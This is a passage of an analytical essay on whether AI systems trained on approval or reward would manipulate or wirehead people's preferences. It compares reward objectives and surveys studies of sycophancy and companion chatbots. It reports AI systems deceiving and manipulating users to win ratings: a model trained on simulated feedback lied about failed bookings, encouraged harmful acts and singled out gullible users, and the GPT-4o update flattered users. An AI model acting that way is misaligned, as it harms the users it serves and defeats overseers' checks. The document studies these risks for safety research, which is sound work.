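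The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished what people want from what they want to want. His unwilling addict craves a drug but, as the political theorist Christian Rostbøll puts it, "does not want to want" it. His willing addict is content with the craving and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded. A third addict, the "wanton", has no view about which of his wants he should act on.

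The pain patient who begged her relatives to take away her stimulator was, at least at those moments, an unwilling addict. A more thorough AI would produce willing addicts by also changing what people want to want. Frankfurt thought that a person's freedom and responsibility don't depend on how they came to endorse their wants, so the wireheaded woman could count as free. His distinction between willing and unwilling addicts protects people better if someone applies it *before* the change and asks whether the novelist wants to become a person who wants this.

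Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment, judges a change in values by the process that caused it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and listens for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever videos a recommender system supplies and becomes obsessed with jazz.

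Their new values are the same, so the values can't explain why Elsa's case is worse. Ammann points to how far each person directed the change and whether they could have slowed it, stopped it or changed its course. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult's methods were designed to keep Elsa from giving up. Finley is somewhere in between.

This standard rules out some changes that might be good. Ammann accepts that nobody should press a button that would instantly make everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. A critic replied that some worthwhile changes can't have a stopping point, just as it may be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge. A patient under anaesthetic can't stop the surgery either, but few people object if the patient agreed beforehand. Ammann saw the appeal of the argument, but still preferred missing some good changes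 to risking much worse ones.

### Four cases

The table applies five criteria to typical examples of each case. "Passes" means that the criterion gives no reason to prevent the change.

| Criterion | Education | Recovery from depression | Heroin addiction | Chosen wireheading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal beforehand | Often fails | Sometimes fails | Passes if the person chose to start | Passes |
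| Approval afterwards | Usually passes | Passes | Varies | Passes |
| Elster: real alternatives that the person knows about | Usually passes | Passes | Fails once stopping is too hard | Depends on the alternatives |
| Frankfurt, applied beforehand: the person wants the new wants | Unclear for young children | Usually passes | Usually fails | Passes |
| Ammann: the person can direct and correct the change | Partly passes | Passes if treatment is voluntary | Fails | Depends on the exit |

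Education is a hard case for any rule that lets people veto changes to their preferences, because many children would veto school. Parents who send a reluctant six-year-old to school are relying partly on the child's later approval. This is reasonable because a decent school leaves its pupils better able to criticise both the school and what it taught them. Some adults conclude that their education was bad for them. Indoctrination also produces grateful adults, but it does so by removing their ability to conclude that it was bad for them. Ammann names education and parenting as cases the theory still has to deal with.

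Depression shows that a refusal, like an approval, can be a product of someone's condition. A patient may refuse treatment because she is sure that nothing will help, and this hopelessness is a symptom of her illness. Someone who favours wireheading could likewise say that the novelist's refusal is a symptom of her ordinary, unimproved brain, and that she will see this once the AI has cured her. But treatment gives most depressed people desires they remember having and wish they had again, whereas the novelist has no wish for the desires that wireheading would give her.

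The criteria differ most clearly on heroin. People often choose the first dose, so a rule that forbids only changes refused beforehand allows the addiction to begin. A rule based on later approval doesn't reliably forbid it either, since some users are content, like the friend in the earlier forum discussion who knew he was wasting away and didn't care. Under both Elster's and Ammann's criteria, the addiction becomes objectionable when the drug takes away the user's ability to stop.

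Chosen wireheading can satisfy every row of the table, though only if the alternatives and the exit are real. An exit needs more than an unlocked door. If the electrode removes all interest in leaving, the woman is no more able to correct her course than an addict is. Someone could instead bring her back to her ordinary state every few years, with her old values and her memories of both lives, and ask her again. Nozick's 1974 machine had an arrangement rather like this: people plugged in for two years at a time and came out briefly to choose the next two. (In Weijers's experiment, 9% of those who refused complained that coming out would be depressing.)

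### If people knew what it felt like

A more careful AI might not wirehead anyone who objected. Instead, it might predict that the novelist would choose wireheading if she knew what it felt like, and treat this as her real preference. The idea behind this is reasonable. The economist Charles Plott suggested in 1996 that people often discover their tastes by trying things, and an adviser who knows that you would love a restaurant helps you by taking you there.

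Whether the prediction matters depends on why she would change her mind. If the experience corrects a false belief, such as that she would be bored, she changes her mind by her own standards. But she learns nothing new from it about whether to abandon her friends, so if it changes her mind about that, it has probably replaced her preference.

Many people would want more heroin, for example, if they knew what it felt like, because they could only know by taking it, and taking it creates the want. Yet many former users know exactly how good it felt and still don't want to go back. So knowing the feeling doesn't settle the matter by itself, and a want that seems to come from knowledge may be the beginning of a craving.

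One way to separate the effect of what someone learned from the effect of being in the changed state would be to let the state wear off and ask again. In the previous section's example, the novelist rated a year of wireheading −10 before the change and +10 after it, and rated ordinary life +3. Suppose she tries wireheading, returns to her ordinary state, remembers it clearly and now rates it −4. Then 6 of the 20 points came from what she learned, and the other 14 came from being in that state. She should still refuse, since she rates ordinary life higher. If she settled at +5, she would have a good reason to accept. The test could mislead, because a lingering craving might raise her rating, or she might have forgotten much of the pleasure.

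We can also check whether her preference depends on the order of the experiences. If she prefers wireheading after trying it last, but prefers writing after returning to it for a year, then each experience produces a preference for itself, and she has no single informed preference for the AI to predict. An AI could then get either answer by choosing which experience to simulate last or how long the trial lasts.

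### The case for letting people choose it

None of this shows that people should never choose wireheading. Some people live in great pain with little prospect of relief, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that someone with chronic pain or depression could reasonably enter the experience machine. The objection that wireheading means giving up a richer life may be false for a dying patient with no dependants. People already make choices that change their values and are hard to reverse, such as having children or entering a monastery, and a liberal society mostly lets them. A well-informed adult who has tried wireheading, returned to normal and thought about it for a year has better grounds for choosing it than most new parents had for having children.

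She can also care about reality and still make this choice. She may think contact with the world is good for her but that this much happiness is worth more, which is the view Rowland attributes to many of the people in Weijers's experiment. Critics who would stop her need a reason that doesn't depend on their attachment to the lives they already lead.

In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine, though he hadn't yet corrected for the large number of traits he tested. If that result is right, many of the first volunteers might choose differently after treatment for depression. A humane policy would offer them treatment first, but wouldn't use it to delay them indefinitely.

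Each departure also affects the people left behind. Suppose acceptance rises linearly from Weijers's 42%, when none of a person's family and friends have entered, to his 68%, when all of them have. After the first 42% enter, acceptance rises to 53%, then to 56%, and levels off at about 57%. About 15 in every 100 people would then enter only because others had. Elster might call some of these choices adaptive, even though they would be voluntary.

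An AI that wanted more volunteers could exploit this without changing anyone's values. Of De Brigard's students, 54% chose reality when they were told nothing about it, and 13% did when they were told it was a prison. An AI that controlled people's jobs, housing and companionship could make ordinary life worse, or neglect to improve it, and then describe both options accurately.

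## Objectives and limits meant to prevent preference manipulation

The novelist's refusal protects her only if the AI's objective gives it enough weight. Under real-time reward, her refusal no longer counts once the AI has changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven other objectives and conclude that all eight either encourage unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be much use.

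### Eight objectives

In the table, *r*ₜ(θ) is the score a person would give to what happens at step *t* if she were in cognitive state θ. Her actual state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θₕ at the end. Σ is the sum over all steps. If outcomes depend on chance, the AI maximises the expected total.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | The idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it |
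| Final reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₕ) | People judge best in hindsight |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ₀) | If later preferences don't count, the AI gains nothing by changing them |
| Natural-shift reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ), averaged over the states θ she might have been in at step *t* without the AI | People change anyway, so use the changes they would have made alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would without the AI | Rule out influence, then serve people as they are |
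| Myopic reward | *r*ₜ(θₜ), one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to exploit changed preferences |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ′), where the designers choose θ′ | One state of mind is the right one to judge from |
| ParetoUD | No single total: Σ *r*ₜ(θ) must be at least as high as under inaction for every reachable θ | Act only if no version of the person would rather the AI did nothing |

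ParetoUD limits the AI to "unambiguously desirable" (UD) policies, meaning those the person would rate at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, whichever cognitive state they could reach they were judging from. Among these policies, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other permitted policy is better by the person's standards in one of those states without being worse by their standards in another.

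### The objectives in a wireheading case

Carroll and colleagues don't test their objectives on wireheading, so the example below applies their formulas to the novelist. As before, she has 40 years left, rates a year of ordinary life at +3, and rates a year of wireheading at −10 before her preferences change and +10 afterwards. The example also assumes that one year of wireheading changes her preferences permanently, after which she rates a year of ordinary life at 0. If the AI does nothing, she lives an ordinary life and her preferences stay the same.

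The last column covers a different situation, in which someone else has already wireheaded her, the equipment runs by itself, and the AI can either leave her wireheaded or restore her old life and preferences.

| Objective | Score for ordinary life | Score for wireheading | What the AI does | If someone has already wireheaded her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 120 | 380 | Wireheads her | Leaves her wireheaded |
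| Final | 120 | 400 | Wireheads her | Leaves her wireheaded |
| Initial | 120 | −400 | Leaves her alone | Leaves her wireheaded |
| Natural-shift | 120 | −400 | Leaves her alone | Leaves her wireheaded |
| Constrained real-time | 120 | Not permitted | Leaves her alone | Leaves her wireheaded |
| Myopic | 3 (one year) | −10 (one year) | Leaves her alone | Leaves her wireheaded |
| Privileged, using her old preferences | 120 | −400 | Leaves her alone | Restores her |
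| Privileged, using her wireheaded preferences | 0 | 400 | Wireheads her | Leaves her wireheaded |
| ParetoUD | Permitted | Not permitted | Leaves her alone | Leaves her wireheaded |

Five of the eight objectives protect her from preference manipulation by the AI, and privileged reward does too if the designers choose her present preferences. But most of this protection ends if someone else changes her preferences first. Only an AI that privileges her old preferences would restore them, and it would do so over her objections.

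Final reward is more dangerous than real-time reward because it never counts the woman's refusal. An AI with real-time reward wireheads her only if it plans at least three years ahead. With final reward, it would do so even if it planned for a single year, because that year is judged by the preferences it has given her. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it. A model can therefore earn a higher rating by influencing people as they read, for instance by flattering them or hiding information.

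Whether natural-shift reward protects the novelist from wireheading depends on the AI's prediction of how her preferences would have changed. Suppose the AI gives a probability *q* that she would have come to approve of wireheading by herself by a certain year. Wireheading her in that year then scores 20*q* − 10, and ordinary life scores 3 − 3*q*. Wireheading scores higher once *q* is above about 57%, even if she still objects when the year arrives, because the formula uses the preferences she might have had rather than her actual ones.

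Constrained real-time reward closes that gap, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it leaves the AI with nothing to do. It would also rule out a therapist or teacher whose work changes what people want. It may still permit illusions. If designers separate beliefs from preferences and constrain only the preferences, the AI can forge her fan letters without violating the constraint. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers who model beliefs separately could score events as she would judge them if her beliefs were correct.

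A myopic AI leaves the novelist alone because the first year is unpleasant by her standards. If the AI could make that year a trial that she rated at +4, it would wirehead her without planning ahead.

The results of privileged reward depend on the choice of θ′. Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to act on what people would want "if [they] knew more, thought faster" as a form of privileged reward. Nobody can be put in that state and asked, so the designers or the AI would have to guess what people would want.

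An AI that stops at "good enough" also gives limited protection. With real-time reward and a target of 100, ordinary life meets the target, so the AI doesn't need to wirehead the novelist. But wireheading meets it too, and the objective gives no reason to prefer one to the other. With a target of 200, only wireheading meets it.

### The costs of scoring by initial preferences

Initial reward seems the natural remedy in the novelist's case, since it holds the AI to what she wanted before the AI affected her. Its main weakness is reward lock-in, in which the AI keeps people's preferences as they were when it started. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happened to stop believing them, it would convert him back.

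Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked example is a milder case. The player, who enjoys only carrying plates, wanders into a far corner of the kitchen and decides to bring back an onion to raise the team's score. Carrying it would make them come to enjoy carrying onions, and they would then spend less time on plates. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore blocks them from picking up the onion or putting it in the pot.

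The same objective could harm users of a therapy chatbot. If a user begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would soon have questioned them on his own. Asking him again every few months whether he endorses them might not solve this, because the chatbot's encouragement may already have made him more attached to them.

Maximising initial reward can also change people's preferences, which it is meant to prevent. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he comes to dislike that life. An AI that maximises initial reward makes him a poet and never stops encouraging him, although he now scores each step at −10. The AI gains nothing from the change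 in his preferences, which is a side effect of living the life he originally wanted.

Under natural-shift and myopic reward, the AI also pushes Derek into poetry. Under real-time reward, which fails in the novelist's case, it leaves him alone. Under final reward, the AI keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him, so his ambition returns in time for him to approve of years he hated while they were happening.

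Some people would defend the poet's life because they think an ideal can be worth unhappiness. Carroll and colleagues find it undesirable for an AI to keep someone constantly unhappy in pursuit of a goal the person no longer holds. Their objection is strong if Derek asks to stop, since initial reward gives his request no weight.

### Why ParetoUD may permit only inaction

Under ParetoUD, the AI does nothing in both the novelist's case and Derek's. But ParetoUD does allow some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is best, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI persuade Taylor either way, but doesn't determine which it should choose.

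That agreement is easily lost. Suppose the AI could find the novelist more readers, which would raise her rating of her ordinary life from +3 to +5 a year. The wireheaded woman sees readers as a nuisance, so her rating of that life would fall from 0 to −1. ParetoUD then forbids the AI from helping. The AI will never create the wireheaded woman, but ParetoUD still counts her rating because the AI could create her.

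A more powerful AI makes this problem worse because it can produce more states of mind, and the preferences in any one of them can rule out an action. If it could produce a version of the novelist who preferred being left alone to anything else, ParetoUD would forbid every action except leaving the novelist alone. The designers could exclude such versions, but then they would be choosing whose preferences count, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

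Kanwal and Tran also think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. This can happen when the versions disagree, because their disagreement can rule out every other policy. Kanwal and Tran attribute it to inaction always passing the test, but that alone would not lead to inaction, because ParetoUD picks a better policy whenever one is available.

ParetoUD can also permit influence that makes someone feel worse. In an example that Carroll and colleagues admit is implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, and the AI can raise his target only by making him anxious about dehydration. If he becomes anxious enough to aim for three, he drinks two. Every version of Charlie thinks two units are better than one, so making him anxious passes the test. But his own daily score falls from −1 to −5, mostly because he now worries.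 The test doesn't count this added worry because each version of Charlie has the same level of worry whatever the AI does. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

### Optimising the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues examine a similar remedy for agent wireheading. An ordinary agent scores each future state by whatever reward function will be installed at that time. Under current-reward optimisation, the agent at step *k* scores every future state by the function installed now:

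*R*(*s*ₖ₊₁; θₖ) + *R*(*s*ₖ₊₂; θₖ) + *R*(*s*ₖ₊₃; θₖ) + …

θₖ is the agent's reward function at step *k*. The agent can't raise this total by installing a function that gives higher rewards, because the new function isn't used to calculate it. But a new function would still change the agent's later actions, so the agent's behaviour depends on whether it considers this when planning.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves around a grid, pushing objects into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also alter the function by standing on certain tiles.

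| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Alters the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Current-reward, planning for changes in its function | Avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks |
| Current-reward, ignoring changes in its function | Neither avoids the user nor alters the function, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The last agent plans as though it will always pursue its present goal, so it has no reason to protect that goal from correction. Carroll and colleagues note that the initial-reward objective becomes essentially the same design if the AI replans at every step using whatever the person wants by then. This reduces lock-in but, like giving present values a veto, it would keep a woman wireheaded once somebody else had changed her preferences.

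Moving the idea from programs to people also weakens the proof behind it. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A person's preferences aren't private, because she acts on them. Suppose the novelist wants to finish a long book, and the AI scores the future by that wish. The score is higher if she writes every day, so the AI has a reason to make her obsessed with writing. It would be changing her preferences to change her behaviour, even though the new preferences never enter the score.

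An AI with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them as a side effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes removing any incentive to control delicate parts of the world, which might include a user's political preferences. This is safe only if the AI's remaining behaviour happens to leave those parts in good condition, a property the paper calls stability. The paper gives a hypothetical counterexample in which the content a user currently finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A recommender that simply served the most interesting content would then radicalise the user, even though it gained nothing from doing so. One such example proves that a system is unstable, but proving stability seems hard.

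The novelist could lose her ambitions in the same way if the shows she enjoyed most in the evenings also made her lose interest in writing. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence covers such side effects, but Everitt and colleagues leave them to future work.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that uses the reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy, which is close to natural-shift reward. Such an agent has no incentive to manipulate the user, but it still has an incentive to learn what the user would have said. They warn that it might interrogate people by force to get this information.

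### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran hold that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit how the systems do this. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, the AI estimates people's wellbeing and tries to increase it, but may use only policies that meet five constraints. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and model beliefs separately.

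| Constraint | What it measures | Could a wireheaded life pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the four layers of preference, added up over time | Yes, if the AI changes all four to match |
| Reflective endorsement | How far the person, judging at the end, would rather things had gone differently | Yes, because she approves |
| Bounded influence | The distance between her preferences and those she would have had under a baseline policy | Not if the limit is tight and the baseline is ordinary life |
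| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences | Not if it relies on illusions, but electrodes and altered wants could pass |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Her control over her own future, when the AI is unsure what she wants | Yes, if the AI becomes sure that she wants nothing else |

Thorough wireheading might improve a person's score on inner coherence, since someone whose wants, goals, identity and values all centre on stimulation from an electrode has no inner conflict. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward. Empowerment matters most when the AI is uncertain about what people want, so an AI could loosen that constraint by giving them simple, predictable wants.

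Epistemic integrity is a useful defence against delusion boxes. It would forbid the forged fan letters because they give the novelist false beliefs about her readers. It is weaker against an AI that tells her only carefully chosen truths.

Most of the protection against altered preferences therefore has to come from bounded influence. This constraint measures the distance, at each time *t*, between the person's average preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline. The distance must never exceed a limit δ, and its sum over time must stay within a budget *B*. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance itself, which is stricter because an AI couldn't get round it by changing her preferences slowly.

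The averages leave a loophole, however. If the novelist's present preferences are at 0, her wireheaded preferences are at 1, and δ is 0.1, an AI certain to wirehead her would break the limit. One that gave her a 10% chance of being wireheaded and otherwise left her alone would move her average preferences by only 0.1, which is allowed if *B* is large enough. If it applied this policy to eight billion people, it would wirehead about 800 million of them. Designers could prevent this by limiting every possible outcome instead of the average.

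Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline unspecified, and say that choosing them involves moral judgments. For an educational system, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline rather than no help. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Whoever sets the baseline has a lot of power, because an AI could wirehead everyone and stay at a distance of zero if the baseline were a world where rival AI systems had already done so.

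Even a well-chosen limit on preference change depends on measuring that change reliably. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the system has to infer them from what people do and say. If the AI subject to the limit also estimates how much it has changed people, it gains from an estimate that is too low. A separate system could do the measuring, but it would still depend on answers and behaviour that the AI can influence.

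### Positive Alignment

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety researchers have concentrated on preventing harm and written too little about what AI should help people achieve. They compare this to twentieth-century psychology, where researchers studied mental illness for decades before taking much interest in living well. They want AI systems to stay safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. Their group includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

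One line of research defines flourishing to include physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. This is harder to fake than pleasure alone. A blissful woman lying alone in a room has no close relationships and probably poor health. But researchers usually measure life satisfaction and sense of purpose by asking people about themselves, so an AI could raise both by changing how people feel about the lives they have.

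Laukkonen and colleagues also welcome attempts by neuroscientists to define flourishing as a set of brain states and dynamics that covers not only pleasure but also how people find meaning and adapt to events. But an AI with enough control over the brain could directly produce any measurable pattern of activity, so a better definition of flourishing would give it a more complicated pattern to produce.

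The proposal partly addresses this problem because it doesn't tell the AI to maximise a single measure of flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against doing so and want wellbeing to remain "a domain in which persons author their own lives". Users and communities would decide what the AI should help them with. Someone might ask for a system that just follows instructions, or for one that holds her to her long-term goals. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish such "consented guidance" from experts imposing goals on people for their own good. They also want many separate bodies, rather than one central authority, to oversee AI.

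The novelist could use this arrangement to rule out wireheading, and independent overseers might notice if an AI was steadily pushing its users towards goals that were easy to meet. The arrangement still needs a rule for what happens when she revises her goals. Alice also chose her own goal when she asked her assistant to help her eat well, but the assistant wore down her commitment to it. An AI that treats a person's first statement of her goals as binding will keep pursuing them after she has outgrown them. But if it accepts every revision and gets credit for meeting the new goals, it gains by encouraging her to want less.

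## Evidence from AI systems trained on engagement and approval

Companies already train AI on signs that people are pleased, such as clicks, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings. These systems can't operate on a brain or run a simulated life, so they can only show whether the argument's early steps happen. If those steps do happen, a system's scores on these measures should sometimes rise while its users do worse, and users should come to want the things that raise the scores.

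Some of the evidence comes from simulated users and some from real people. Researchers can train a system on simulated users until it finds a harmful strategy, but doing this with real people would be unethical. However, simulated users are based on assumptions about how people behave, which may be wrong.

### Training on simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict how a recommender will change its users' preferences before anyone deploys it. The method learns from data how preferences change, compares the predicted changes with a set of "safe" ones, and penalises the recommender for departing from them. With simulated users, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe changes than unpenalised ones. The predictions would be harder to check with real users.

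Language models can influence people in more ways than recommender systems can, because they hold conversations with users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case, but within a few rounds of training it had learned harmful strategies in all four settings tested.

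| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encourage violence, theft and drug use |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking had worked | Lie about failed bookings, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
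| Politics | Agreement | Agree with any view, however extreme |

The advice setting is closest to the wireheading argument because the model raised its later ratings by first changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic.

The researchers also tested whether the model would single out susceptible people. In one version of the therapy setting, 98% of users gave sensible feedback and 2% were easily led. The model learned to give sound advice to the majority and to encourage the easily led users in whatever harmful things they wanted to do. The users' background descriptions contained hints about who was gullible, but the model still identified these users when the researchers removed the hints. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

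Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying and learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

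How much this matters for real products depends on whether real people reward manipulation as these simulated users did. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that a small minority would, and their 2% result suggests that a small minority is enough. Their experiments are less informative about long-term plans, because training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training on one or two steps.

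### When real people give the ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update's training added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. A small number of users tried the new model before launch and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, and the company trusted the users' ratings. In an earlier statement, quoted by the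 software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is a real case of an approval measure rising as a product got worse. It fits premise 1 only partly, because ratings were one reward among several, alongside measures of accuracy and safety. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode counts against premise 3, because three days of flattery didn't change people enough to keep them from complaining, and their complaints stopped the system.

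Anthropic's data on its Claude models show more directly how people rate conversations that might harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make their moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 100,000 such cases in that time.

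Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it probably isn't just due to people rating conversations about their relationships more highly than conversations about code.

When there were signs that harm had already happened, ratings differed sharply by the type of harm. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, even though some had ended relationships or confronted imaginary conspirators. These users resemble people inside a delusion box. Ratings were much lower from users who had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me".

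The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't see how the same person would have rated a better answer. Many users had asked for what they got, including moral verdicts on their partners and scripted messages to send to them, so some of the approval may reflect a settled wish to hand decisions over to the AI.

If people approve of such answers, training on their approval might produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. For each prompt, a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, chose the best of up to 32 answers from Claude. The model had also been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random.

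In one of five experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled AIs: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming AI, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

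### Wanting, liking and loneliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a steering vector to make five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity, in larger or smaller amounts, to change its behaviour. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, which is long enough to see whether a pleasing AI keeps its appeal.

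In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But each week, people who had been talking to warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of wanting more. This difference averaged 6 points and widened slightly during the month. At the end, they were also about 6 points keener than the others to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions therefore influenced people's preferences, though the comparison was with a colder AI rather than no AI.

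Section 3 described electrodes that increase wanting without increasing pleasure. A milder version of that gap seems to exist here, but one of the trial's most striking figures makes it look larger than it is. Kirk and colleagues used sadness at the end of conversations to measure wanting, and sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
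|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would have shown this combination if the two changes were unrelated. The lower actual figure means that wanting and liking moved together more often than expected by chance. Sadness also rose, mainly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the AI.

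The random assignment gives better evidence. Talking to a warm AI instead of a cold one increased the share of people who showed the dependency pattern by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. The increase was about 9 points, or one extra person in every 11, when people who had emotional conversations with a warm AI were compared with people who had political conversations with a cold one.

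Kirk and colleagues did not detect that any of this made people better or worse off. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, and the difference in social health was too small to distinguish from zero. People who discussed their emotions for a month did end up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) Letting the AI remember earlier conversations mostly made no difference. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), which describes a five-day trial with 992 people, reports that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information.

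An AI can also make people less satisfied with the alternatives to it. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had American adults discuss personal problems with an AI every other day for three weeks. The experiment had 1,364 participants, including a group with no AI. People who talked to a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who talked to a neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent just as much time with other people. But they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and this seemed to partly explain their lower satisfaction.

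A recommender or companion that gains when users prefer it to their friends would benefit from this effect without having to interfere with the friendships. The result needs replicating, because the researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main one.

Heavier chatbot use often goes with worse outcomes, but the cause is hard to establish. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started from the same level. The researchers randomly assigned text or voice and the type of topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month might have talked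 for longer. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has a similar limitation, though it followed its participants, users of Character.AI (a service for talking to AI characters), for longer, about a year. Sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether.

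Randomised trials of AI companions have found less. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

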